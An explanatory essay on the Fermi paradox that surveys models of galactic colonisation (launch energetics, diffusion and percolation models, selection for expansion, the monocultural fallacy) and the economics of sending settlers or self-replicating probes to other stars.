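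| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch time is how long the Dyson sphere would need to collect sunlight to send at least two probes to every reachable galaxy.

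Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their most vulnerable assumptions. At 0.99c, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes that must be sent for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of such specks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that each of the most distant galaxies needs 31 probes, and they allow 40. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy.

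Another difficulty with the fission design is that the rocket is supposed to consume itself until only 30 grams remain, but a chain reaction needs far more uranium than that. A payload of 100 kilograms would leave room for a small reactor. The energy needed rises in proportion to the payload, so the half hour would become about ten weeks, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

Nobody knows how to build any of these machines, and the figures show only that energy would not be the obstacle. But a civilisation with this kind of launcher could aim a probe directly at almost every star in our Galaxy, instead of spreading from neighbour to neighbour, and finish in two or three generations of probes. Settlers might also come from other galaxies. At 0.5c, probes launched two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million of them.

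### Slow growth and moving stars

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, argued that Hart had confused the speed of the ships with the speed at which settlement spreads. For example, Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and Americans now explore the Solar System. Each step took centuries or millennia, and the earlier powers declined in the meantime. Their paper, published in *Icarus* in 1981, gives the main calculation supporting very slow settlement.

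They also argued that any old civilisation must keep its population nearly stable. If the human population kept growing by 2 per cent a year, then within 500 years it would fill every habitable planet out to 50 parsecs (160 light years) as densely as the Earth, even if the settlers could expand at the speed of light. Growth would then have to slow down.

Newman and Sagan took their mathematics from population biology, where similar equations describe how muskrats spread through central Europe after people introduced them there in 1905. Individuals wander at random, and their numbers in each place grow until they reach a local limit. In the simplest version the front advances at

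v = 2√(γD)

where γ is the growth rate and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how far and how often individuals move. Slower growth therefore means a slower front.

In the model for settlers, the diffusion coefficient D increases with population density, on the assumption that a crowded planet is more likely to launch ships. If the total population never grows, its density falls as people spread through a larger volume, and they become less likely to move on. If D is also proportional to density, settlers take 32 times as long to reach twice the distance.

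Newman and Sagan found that, with zero population growth, settlers from the nearest civilisation would need 13 billion years to reach the Earth, which is longer than the Galaxy has existed. With slow growth up to a limit, they would need 30 million years in the 1978 version, or 3 million according to the later summary by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues. Newman and Sagan doubted that any civilisation would keep colonising for that long. Eric Jones had assumed faster growth and found that the settlement front would move at about 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. Ships travelling at 0.1c would then settle the Galaxy in ten to twenty million years.

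So the 13-billion-year figure depends on the assumption that crowding drives people to the stars. Wright and colleagues find this dubious. Starships could never carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet, and those who left to escape the crowds would typically spend the rest of their lives on board. Europeans settled America in small numbers, for various social and political reasons, once they had ships that could cross the ocean, and not because Europe was full. A civilisation with a stable population could likewise launch a ship every few thousand years for other reasons, and its colonies could do the same.

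Newman and Sagan also treated the stars as fixed, although stars drift past one another all the time. To find the longest time that settlement could take, Wright and colleagues let them move and gave the settlers very modest abilities:

- ships that travel at 10⁻⁴c, or 30 kilometres per second, about as fast as present interplanetary probes;
- one launch from each settlement every 10,000 years;
- a range of 10 parsecs (33 light years);
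- no technical progress after the first launch.

Such a ship takes roughly 100,000 years to reach a neighbouring star. The stars drift relative to each other at about the same speed as the ships, so each settlement keeps gaining new neighbours to colonise over that time. Its colonies drift away and meet new stars too. Wright and colleagues compare the process to the mixing of a gas. Stars at different distances from the centre of the Galaxy also orbit at different rates, which spreads the settlements further. Settlements fill the whole Galaxy in at most 10⁸ to 10⁹ years.

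The speed and launch rate are conservative assumptions, but the durability of the ships is not. The ships have to work after 100,000 years in space, or more than 300,000 at full range. A living crew would go through about 4,000 generations in 100,000 years.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated settlement spreading through up to 10,000 moving systems. They found that the settlement front crosses the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, however slow the ships are, because the fastest stars carry settlers at about 100 kilometres per second. The front leaves unsettled systems behind it, but these fill up quickly. About 36 doublings turn one settlement into a hundred billion, so the Galaxy has had time to fill unless settlements have to wait more than 270 million years between launches. For ships with a range of ten light years, waits that long would require fewer than about one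 system in 20,000 to be usable. These results assume that settlements last for ever and keep sending ships.

### Colonies that stop sending ships

In 1993 the engineer Geoffrey Landis dropped the second of these assumptions. Landis (1993), in *The Fermi paradox*, proposed a model that works as follows:

1. Ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few neighbouring stars.
2. Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops a culture of its own.
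3. With probability P the new culture sends ships to its unsettled neighbours. With probability 1 − P it never sends any.
4. Each new colony repeats the process.

Mathematicians call this a percolation problem, after the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. Suppose that every star has six neighbours. A new colony's founders came from one of them, which leaves five to settle. If all five are free and P is one third, an average of 1.7 of them will become colonies that send ships of their own. Settlement needs an average of only one to keep going, so the critical value of P would be 0.2. But settlers from another direction have often taken some of the five already, which raises the critical value to about 0.31 on a regular cubic grid.

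If P is below the critical value, every expansion ends after a finite number of colonies, leaving a cluster whose outer colonies are all of the kind that never sends ships. Above the critical value, expansion can continue indefinitely, but it leaves small empty regions enclosed by such colonies. Close to the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be of any size. Wiley reports that Landis chose a P of one third and about five neighbours, which puts his model close to the critical value.

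The model has an advantage over most explanations of Fact A because it allows civilisations to expand and requires only that enough of their colonies lose interest. But one third is a guess, and there is no known reason why P should lie near or below the critical value. *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) describes a variant in which settlement spreads slowly in an irregular, branching pattern around large voids. If we live in one of these voids, looking for civilisations near the Sun would be a poor strategy.

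Wiley objects that the barrier around a cluster lasts only if the colonies in it never die or change their minds. In a run with six neighbours and a P of one third, expansion stopped. Wiley then gave each colony a lifetime of 20 steps, and the settlers filled the grid because dying colonies opened gaps that others could pass through. If colonies die too early, though, the whole civilisation disappears. A 1 per cent chance per step that a colony switches from one type to the other also let the settlers fill the grid. These runs count steps rather than years, so they show that the barrier eventually leaks but not how soon. But the barrier would have to hold for hundreds of millions of years, during which the stars that form it would drift apart. Settlers with long-range probes could also send them past it.

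Claudius Gros had already allowed for changes of mind in a short paper of 2005 and reached the opposite conclusion. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, divides civilisations into an expanding group E and a stagnant group S, and counts each colony as a civilisation of its own:

dE/dt = (g − e_E − c_E) E + c_S S + b_E

dS/dt = c_E E − (e_S + c_S) S + b_S

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds new ones. Expanding and stagnant civilisations arise independently at the rates b_E and b_S, and go extinct at the rates e_E and e_S. Expanding civilisations become stagnant at the rate c_E, and stagnant ones start expanding again at the rate c_S. Gros shows that if civilisations lose interest in expanding often enough, their numbers level off instead of growing exponentially. That level could be well above one per galaxy, so the Galaxy might contain many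 civilisations that expand from time to time and still not be full.

It follows from these equations that the numbers stay constant only if

g < e_E + c_E × e_S / (e_S + c_S)

The fraction on the right is the share of stagnant civilisations that die before they regain the wish to expand. The condition means that a civilisation must found fewer than one colony on average over its whole life, however often it revives. Suppose that a stagnant civilisation would survive for ten million years on average, but typically regains interest in expanding after 100,000. Then the fraction is about 1 per cent, and a civilisation that dies only while stagnant goes through about a hundred periods of expansion. A steady state is possible only if those hundred periods together produce fewer than one colony on average. Wiley's colonies also change their minds, but while they are expanding they found enough new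 ones to fill the grid. Gros does not estimate the rates. The low average would also have to hold for every species, because a single species whose colonies averaged more than one new colony each would multiply exponentially. Assuming this without a reason comes close to what Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy, which is explaining the absence by a behaviour that every culture would have to share at all times.

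Gros also considers a civilisation that never stops founding colonies, but whose colonies lack its enthusiasm for expansion and found none of their own. The number of colonies then grows only linearly with time. At one colony every 10,000 years, settling a hundred billion stars would take 10¹⁵ years.

### Settlements that die and worlds that nobody can use

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also asked what the Galaxy would look like long after the front had passed. They assumed only a fraction f of star systems can be settled. They call this the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a planet turns out to be habitable but impossible to settle. They also gave settlements a finite average lifetime T_s. A settlement counts as dead when it can no longer send ships or its inhabitants have permanently stopped wanting to, and its world then becomes available to others.

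Let X be the share of usable systems that are settled at a given time, and T_l the average time a settlement takes to launch a ship to another usable system. Then

dX/dt = X(1 − X) / T_l − X / T_s

The first term counts new settlements and the second counts deaths. The two balance when

X = 1 − T_l / T_s

If settlements die before they can launch a ship, X, the fraction of usable systems that are settled, falls to zero. If they last much longer than T_l, the time between a settlement's launches, nearly every usable system is settled. For lifetimes in between, the Galaxy is permanently inhabited but some usable systems are empty. The chance that one of these stays empty for a time t is exp(−Xt / T_l).

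In one example from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, ships have a range of ten light years and travel at 0.01c, 3 per cent of systems are usable, and settlements last a million years. Usable systems are so sparse that a settlement usually has to wait for the motion of the stars to bring one within range, and T_l is about 350,000 years. About 65 per cent of the usable systems are settled at any time. The formula gives the Earth about a 15 per cent chance of remaining unvisited for a million years, while they quote roughly 10 per cent.

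A million years is short compared with the Earth's history, and was chosen because of how long the simulations ran. In the same example, the chance of remaining unvisited for ten million years is about six in a billion. Long gaps are possible only if X is very small. If T_l is a million years, a usable Earth has a reasonable chance of staying empty for a billion years only if settlements last just 0.1 per cent or so longer than T_l, and there is no known reason for such a close match.

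Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues do not need the Earth to have been unsettled for that long, however, because Fact A is about the present. They argue that a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace. The range of partly settled galaxies that fits the evidence depends on how far back we could detect a settlement, which they say needs a study of its own. The range is wide if a settlement from five million years ago could have escaped our notice, but much narrower if we could detect one from a hundred million years ago.

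Their simulations also produced a kind of gap that the equation misses. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but took 210,000 years on average to launch a ship, so the equation predicts an empty Galaxy. Instead, settlers survived in pockets where usable systems happened to lie close together, and when one settlement died, its neighbours took over its world. Large unsettled regions surrounded these pockets. In a run where a few clusters of some tens of systems persisted, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlement.

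It is unclear how much this would help over longer periods. The run with the 125,000-year settlements covered about six million years, but stars take on the order of a hundred million years to mix through the Galaxy. If the 89 per cent chance applied independently to each million years, the chance of a hundred million empty years would be about one in 100,000.

The Earth might also be unsettled because it is not one of the usable worlds. Perhaps its biology is incompatible with that of the settlers, or they leave inhabited planets alone. It could then remain unsettled for ever in a full Galaxy, but many other stars should have settlements, and some of those might be detectable.

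These results show that Hart's conclusion does not follow from Fact A alone. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues identify the conditions under which it fails but do not estimate how likely they are. They also leave out improvements in ships and differences between settlements. In reality, the fastest-expanding settlements would probably dominate, shrinking the gaps.

### Biological settlers and machines

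Several of these limits apply mainly to living settlers. Newman and Sagan's slow front depends on people moving when their planet is crowded. Machines can build copies whenever they have materials and energy, so population growth doesn't limit their spread. They also take much less energy to send, since they can be far lighter. Freitas's 500-tonne payload has 1/20,000 the mass of Ashworth's ship. A dormant machine may also endure a 100,000-year voyage better than 4,000 generations of crew would.

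Machines and settlers who need a particular kind of planet differ most in how many worlds they can use. The 3 per cent in Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' example is plausible for such settlers, but a machine might need only metal, rock and starlight, which most systems could probably supply. In their model, if at least about 40 per cent of systems are usable, ships with a range of ten light years can reach nearly all of them in a series of hops. Settlements can then launch ships almost as fast as they can build them. If settlements last a million years, the chance that a usable system stays empty for that long is practically zero. Gaps remain only if settlements fail almost as soon as they can found new ones.

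The models in which colonies lose interest in expansion assume that colonies change, but they do not depend on biology. Wiley expects an advanced civilisation to consist of intelligent machines that explore and colonise in the same ships. If the machines' values can drift, the models of Landis and Gros apply to them as well as to us. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that direct launches leave little opportunity for drift, because only one or two steps separate the original civilisation from its most distant colonies. That would make it easier either to keep an expansion going or to enforce a decision to stop.

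Machines would also have little reason to prefer the Earth to an asteroid. They could settle the Solar System and leave Fact A true.

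## Why a single expanding civilisation would be enough

Even if ships could settle the Galaxy in a few hundred million years, civilisations might not launch them. Most of the rival explanations that Hart considered assume that extraterrestrials could travel but do not want to. Hart and later writers reply that at least one civilisation would. They give reasons to expect a tendency to spread, and add that the tendency can be rare, because one expanding civilisation among thousands could fill the Galaxy.

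### Three grounds for expecting expansion

One argument comes from biology, where living things multiply until something stops them. Wright and colleagues point to mould, which spreads to the edge of its dish, and plants, which thicken until no sunlight reaches the forest floor. Over most of the Earth, a shortage of water, phosphorus or nitrogen limits growth, and life captures only about 5 per cent of the available solar energy. An intelligent species can push back such limits by using energy, as people do when they desalinate seawater or irrigate a desert. Wright and colleagues conclude that energy is the only practical limit on a species able to travel in space, and other stars would supply more of it.

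Selection also favours expansion, because even if nearly everyone prefers to stay at home, those who spread come to outnumber those who stay. Suppose that 1,000 star systems have settlements and 999 of them never send ships. The other founds a colony every 10,000 years, and so does each of its colonies. This group doubles in that time, so it has 1,024 settlements after 100,000 years, which is a majority, and more than a million after 200,000 years. The wish to expand can therefore be very rare at first and still become common, as long as colonies tend to inherit it.

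The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how selection would act at the edge of a settled region. Colonies grow, then launch "seeds" towards new stars, and most seeds die on the way. In simplified form, the number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the wealth a colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose that G is greater than 1 at the settlement front. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1 and the colonies at the front are moving as fast as they can without dying out. Whatever the first colonists wanted, the front ends up in the hands of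 those who behave as if only speed mattered.

Hanson's result assumes that colonists differ in their values, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars. The process also has to run for many generations, but direct launches over very long distances involve few, as *Space races* points out. Hanson later added, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour.

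The model also complicates the argument from absence. Few colonists stay far behind the front, and the stragglers hurry to catch up instead of building large structures. Hanson therefore predicts lone inhabited systems like ours within large quiet regions full of unused resources. If that is right, selection makes expansion more likely but harder to see from behind the front. Observers should still find a wall of colonisation, perhaps far away. Later the same year, in *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson expected colonists to change the places they settle in ways we would notice, which fits poorly with the earlier model.

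The remaining argument is that more energy helps with almost any goal, even without animal instincts or competition. A civilisation devoted to art, mathematics or prayer could do more of it with more power. Hanson argues that even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and would want to spread out so that one disaster could not kill them all. This applies even to a civilisation with a single will, which has no rival factions for selection to act on. Centauri Dreams quotes an advocate of self-replicating probes who gives three reasons to send them, namely scouting, the advantage of arriving first and insurance against disaster, and who sees indifference as the only reason not to.

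That list leaves out the effort and danger involved. More energy can be useful and still not be worth fetching from another star, so this reason supports only a presumption in favour of expansion.

### Hart's Vegans and the monocultural fallacy

Hart tested the sociological explanations on an example he called the Contemplation Hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations care about spiritual matters and have no interest in space. This might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III did not visit the Earth in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC, or of any later millennium, might have been less spiritual and more curious. Even if Vegan society were so rigid, or Vegan psychology so fixed, that the Vegans never changed, the hypothesis would not explain the absence of the civilisations around Procyon, Sirius and Altair.

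Hart concluded that a sociological explanation works only if it applies "to every race in the Galaxy, and at every time", so one that works for 90 per cent of civilisations is not enough. He accepted that one or two might have destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, but not that every one of 10,000 had done so.

Hart also objected that nobody had proposed a way of testing such explanations, and that accepting one would mean giving up a scientific approach. This objection is weaker, because a true explanation can be hard to test. He noted that no theory could establish that most extraterrestrials stay at home, because humans are the only technological species anyone has studied. The same lack of evidence prevents any theory from establishing that most of them travel.

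Wright and colleagues, who named the monocultural fallacy, added that a species is not a single culture. Before the fifteenth century, European culture as a whole had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet groups within Europe did it twice. Settlement would create more such groups, as in Landis's model. "An interstellar Napoleon" could not control anyone further away than light travels in a lifetime. Any restraint on expansion therefore has to hold for every faction, as well as for every species and period.

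Wright and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that only a few spacefaring species have ever existed, so it is a small coincidence that they all stayed at home. This concedes Hart's conclusion that such species are rare. The second is that faster-than-light communication would allow a single culture to cover a galaxy, but known physics rules it out.

They treat self-destruction the same way. A constant yearly risk of extinction will eventually kill any civilisation confined to one planet. But once a civilisation has a self-sufficient colony elsewhere, survivors can resettle the home world after a disaster. Expansion continues even if colonies keep dying, as long as they usually establish others first. To explain the absence of megastructures, self-destruction must therefore strike every civilisation before it spreads.

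*On the Question of Interstellar Travel* is an example of the fallacy. It calls Hart's conclusion absurd because one can just as easily suppose that extraterrestrials are all "out there" talking to one another, with no need to travel. Perhaps most of them are, but the reply works only if none of them ever wants to travel.

The argument that every faction would have to hold back is weaker for a civilisation whose factions still share their home planet, because a government there might be able to stop the few who want to leave.

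### The arithmetic of independent choices

In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the radio astronomer Frank Drake complained that arguments like Tipler's "assume the possible to be the inevitable". The argument does not need expansion to be inevitable for any particular civilisation, however. Suppose that N civilisations are able to expand, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that none of them expands is

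(1 − p)^N

If each of Hart's 10,000 civilisations independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the probability that none expands is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An explanation for why civilisations don't expand could hold for 99 per cent of them and still leave about a hundred that do.

| Civilisations able to expand | Silence if p = 0.01% | Silence if p = 1% | Silence if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
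| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |

If there are ten civilisations and each has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, probably none will expand. With 10,000 civilisations, each one's chance of expanding must be below about one in 14,000 for it to be more likely than not that none does.

Michael Gerver, a plasma physicist who also wrote to Physics Today, thought p could be that small. Tipler had estimated that launching a few probes would cost about 30 billion dollars and produce no results for 10,000 years. Gerver observed how hard it was to raise such sums for fusion research, which might produce results in ten or twenty years, and could "easily believe" that the chance of a given species paying for probes was below one in ten billion. Every habitable planet in the Galaxy might then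 have an intelligent species without any of them having launched probes. But Gerver was judging by the budgets of one century. A species that survives for a million years can reconsider every year, and may become far richer.

Several partial explanations could also be enough together. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) reports a suggestion by Dobler that no single explanation is sufficient, but that several might between them cover every kind of civilisation. They work even better if every civilisation faces all of them. If there are five obstacles, and each independently stops 90 per cent of the civilisations that meet it, only one civilisation in 100,000 gets past all five, and the chance that none of 10,000 does is about 90 per cent. Hart was right that one such obstacle would not be enough, but a handful would be. They would have to be independent and permanent, though. If civilisations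 could retry an obstacle every thousand years, it would soon stop fewer than 90 per cent of them.

### A cause that restrains everyone

The tiny numbers in the table come from multiplying, and multiplying is correct only if the civilisations' choices are independent. Suppose instead that with probability q some common cause holds all of them back. Otherwise they choose independently as before. The probability of silence becomes

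q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N

which can never be less than q. If q is 10 per cent, the probability of silence among 10,000 civilisations is also about 10 per cent, instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Adding more civilisations makes no difference.

Partial dependence has a similar effect. Suppose the 10,000 civilisations fall into ten types, and all members of a type behave alike. If each type has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the probability that none expands is about 90 per cent, because there are only ten independent choices.

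Our ignorance of p has the same effect. Nobody has measured p, and the 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that p is below one in a million, for reasons we have not discovered, should give silence a probability of at least nearly 10 per cent. The calculation then doesn't justify near-certainty that civilisations are rare. The conclusion depends on how q compares with the probability that there are few civilisations to begin with.

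The dispute therefore depends on whether a common cause exists. Ćirković makes the same distinction using Brin's term "non-exclusivity". An explanation is better if it relies on a few causes with wide effects than if it needs many separate causes that happen to have the same result. By this standard, a gamma-ray burst that causes extinctions across much of the Galaxy is a better explanation than nuclear war on every inhabited planet, since politics on one planet has no connection with politics on another.

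Physical obstacles are the most natural common causes because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* goes further, arguing that only stable factors such as the difficulty of interstellar travel are universal enough. But civilisations might also reach the same decision independently because they face the same facts, much as engineers on different planets would all discover that round wheels roll best. The main candidates are that everyone would judge the drawbacks of expansion to outweigh the benefits, that wants run out or growth ends in collapse, and that some authority can enforce a ban.

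According to Wright and colleagues, an explanation based on unsustainable growth must name a mechanism that prevents new colonies from forming, not just one that prevents overcrowding in existing colonies. The mechanism must also work for all species and all their colonies, at all times. The same tests suit any other proposed explanation.

*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a shared culture of restraint could become universal only if it had a competitive advantage over its rivals. It would also have to reach other civilisations, by radio or ship, before any of them began to spread. Shared reasoning could also favour expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that sending seeds to other stars becomes the rational choice for any civilisation whose space industry can run itself.

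### Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in their 1983 paper "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". Its best-known line is "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence", according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*. This is an objection to the observational part of the argument and doesn't address any of the three grounds for expansion. It is also too sweeping, because failing to find something is evidence against it whenever a search would probably have found it if it existed.

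Their argument that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes bears more directly on motives. A tool that might destroy its owner would not serve the owner's goals, which weakens the claim that more energy serves almost any goal. The danger could give all civilisations the same reason not to build such probes, since any that could design them could also discover the risk. The science-fiction writer and physicist Gregory Benford argued similarly in Physics Today that a society wise enough to plan for a thousand years would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home.

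Tipler's answer was to build in safeguards, and *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes one modelled on living cells, which can divide only a limited number of times. A counter in the probe would run down with each copy and, when it ran out, corrupt the probe's memory. A single civilisation that trusted this safeguard would be enough to colonise the Galaxy. The danger of runaway probes is also no reason not to send settlers. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, two more of the letter-writers, thought it "very silly" to hand the Galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry people, but they still expected people to fill it within 100 million years.

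Sagan and Newman's most interesting argument is that selection works against expansion. In a passage Hanson quotes, they reason that territorially aggressive societies do not survive long after inventing weapons that can destroy them. The survivors have learned to live with others in mutual respect, and this must hold "with very high precision" for every state and individual. On this view, the only societies that last long enough to colonise much of the Galaxy are those least likely to build an empire.

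This is a plausible common cause, because the same weapons would threaten every civilisation that develops them. But it works only if expansion and aggression go together, and a peaceful society could still settle lifeless, unclaimed systems. The selection also has to finish before a civilisation spreads beyond one planet. If an aggressive society founds a self-sufficient colony before it destroys itself, its descendants survive, and Hanson's kind of selection then favours those of its colonies that spread fastest.

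Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate ended without a clear winner. Sagan argued for extraterrestrials from the Copernican principle, the assumption that the Earth is not special. But the same principle can support Tipler. If we are typical in having evolved intelligence, we are presumably also typical in wanting to explore, and humans are already working on machines that can copy themselves.

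### Instincts, machines and human history

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, calls the step from "life fills all available niches" to interstellar colonisation a non sequitur. He argues that filling every niche is a result of natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and not a property of life or intelligence itself. A civilisation of machines, or of minds copied into computers, has no genes to pass on and can make copies of itself whenever it likes. Ćirković finds it inconsistent to explain human ambition by evolution and then expect that ambition to survive once biological evolution has stopped.

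This is a sound reply to the comparison with mould, but a much weaker one to the argument from selection, which does not need genes or instincts. Selection acts wherever settlements differ, pass on their habits and found new settlements at different rates. Self-copying machines could meet these conditions as well as animals do. To escape selection, a civilisation would have to prevent such differences from arising, or never send out the first copies.

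Ćirković also challenges the idea that a civilisation would always want more energy from elsewhere. Fusion converts less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into energy, and he estimates that the gravity of the dead star left behind could supply at least ten times as much. A thrifty civilisation could therefore stay at home for an immensely long time and would never need to expand, though some might choose to. In his 2009 review Ćirković conceded that his own version of this solution "modestly violates" non-exclusivity, because it depends on how many civilisations put efficiency first. His compact "city-state" would also use all the energy of its own planetary system. Even if every civilisation followed his model, they would still enclose or otherwise exploit their own stars, though they would not settle the Galaxy.

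Hart observed that humans have colonised every part of the globe they could. Ćirković replies that colonial expansion has been the exception in history, with no more than two dozen imperial powers against countless city-states. He admits that this is his weakest argument, but adds that using history to predict expansion is just as weak. His objection applies mainly to the biological ground, for which humans are the only intelligent example. Even there it doesn't answer Hart's point, because those two dozen powers were enough to take over much of the world.

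The better objection is that human colonies are a poor sample, because they all come from one species on one planet. John Daugman, another of Tipler's critics in Physics Today, was surprised that Tipler had not also concluded that extraterrestrials "drive Chevys, eat Wonder Bread". In Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020), Wright warns against assuming that others would treat inhabited worlds the way European conquerors treated inhabited lands.

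Interstellar colonisation would also take much longer. European colonists could expect to arrive within months and profit within their lifetimes. Benford pointed out that humans have never planned a research programme to produce results after 1,000 years, let alone 10,000. The history of colonisation is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone would pay for a voyage that long.

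## Whether expansion is worth its cost

A civilisation that could reach other stars, and had some wish to, might still do better by using the same resources at home. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. Distance makes it very large, because returns from another star take decades at best to arrive, while an investment at home could grow during that time.

### The price of waiting

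Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking paper written in 1978, considers a merchant who ships goods to another planet, exchanges them there and brings the proceeds back. If each leg takes N years and the interest rate is r, the voyage pays only if

revenue ≥ cost × (1 + r)^(2N)

To be worthwhile, a trading voyage has to earn the merchant at least as much as a bond would have. At 3 per cent interest, a round trip that takes 200 years as measured at home has to bring back about 370 times its cost. Travelling close to the speed of light doesn't lower that figure. At 0.8c, the trip lasts only 120 years for the crew, long enough for money to grow just 35-fold, but Krugman points out that the bond stays at home and earns interest for all 200 years.

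The merchant does not have to live until the ship returns, because someone else could buy the claim, but this requires a market that lasts for centuries. Without one, those who pay for the voyage receive nothing.

In *The arithmetic of interstellar travel*, the economist John Quiggin (2013) estimated the cost of a space colony by scaling up the cost of the Apollo programme. Apollo took 12 astronauts to the Moon, about one light-second away, for roughly 100 billion dollars. At that rate, sending 10,000 colonists would cost about 100 trillion dollars per light-second. Sending them to a planet 1,200 light years away would cost about as much as the world would produce, at its present rate, over the age of the universe. Quiggin compared this with settling them in Australia, which for 10 trillion dollars could give them more land than a typical European country has, 10,000 mansions and food for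 life.

Several readers objected that the cost does not rise in proportion to distance. A ship coasts through empty space, so its launch energy depends on its mass and speed, and a longer voyage mainly requires more supplies and more reliable machinery. Ashworth's ship for 10,000 people would need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules however far it went. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about 10¹⁷ dollars, which is tens of millions of times less than Quiggin's total but still about a thousand years of the world's present output. Quiggin's calculation is therefore wrong, but the conclusion still holds for a civilisation no richer than ours.

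Quiggin also argued that anyone able to live between the stars for thousands of years would not need planets. That may be true, but they would still need energy and raw materials, which they would find around stars.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, doubted that resources would draw settlers even to the asteroids, though he offered this as an argument worth examining, not as his settled view. The metals in the asteroids are worth a vast sum at today's prices, but prices would fall if anyone delivered them in bulk. Mining made up only 1.2 per cent of world output in 2016, and about half of that was coal. Buyers care about the cost of the next tonne. Armstrong compared this to a thirsty person caring more about a glass of water a metre away than about a reservoir beyond the mountains. Solar power and manufacturing without gravity might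 be worthwhile in space, but neither requires going far from Earth.

These figures come from an economy that still has plenty of untapped resources on its own planet. Mining is a small share of output partly because ore is still cheap. One commenter replied that about ten more doublings of energy use would use most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that at the present rate of growth this would happen within a few centuries. Armstrong's argument may hold until then, but most of the civilisations that concern us would be far older.

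### What a probe could earn

A machine that can copy itself could collect far more energy than it takes to send. A two-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in a day. At its destination, it could build robots that build more robots and solar collectors until a swarm surrounds the star. Around a star like the Sun, the swarm could collect 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, about 10¹⁶ times the probe's kinetic energy. Such a star shines for billions of years, so the total could exceed 10²⁵ times the probe's kinetic energy. The colony could also launch more probes without using anything from the home system.

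The colony could return some of the value as information. It could run experiments, test new designs or make entertainment, and transmit the results. This work suits a distant colony because it can happen in many places at once, and a blueprint takes few resources to send.

The returns would still come late. At a discount rate of r a year, a return after t years is worth (1 − r)^t of its face value today. For small r, this is nearly the same as Krugman's formula.

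| Discount rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.048 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 7% | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³² |

At 3 per cent, waiting 1,000 years removes all but about six parts in a hundred trillion of the value. But a return of 10¹⁶ times the cost is large enough to survive even that. If the first year's return is R times the cost, the mission breaks even when R(1 − r)^t = 1, so the longest delay that still pays is

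t = ln R / −ln(1 − r)

For R = 10¹⁶, ln R is 36.8. At 3 per cent, −ln(1 − r) is 0.0305, so the longest delay is about 1,200 years; at 7 per cent, it is about 500 years. Also counting the returns from later years would add roughly 115 years at 3 per cent.

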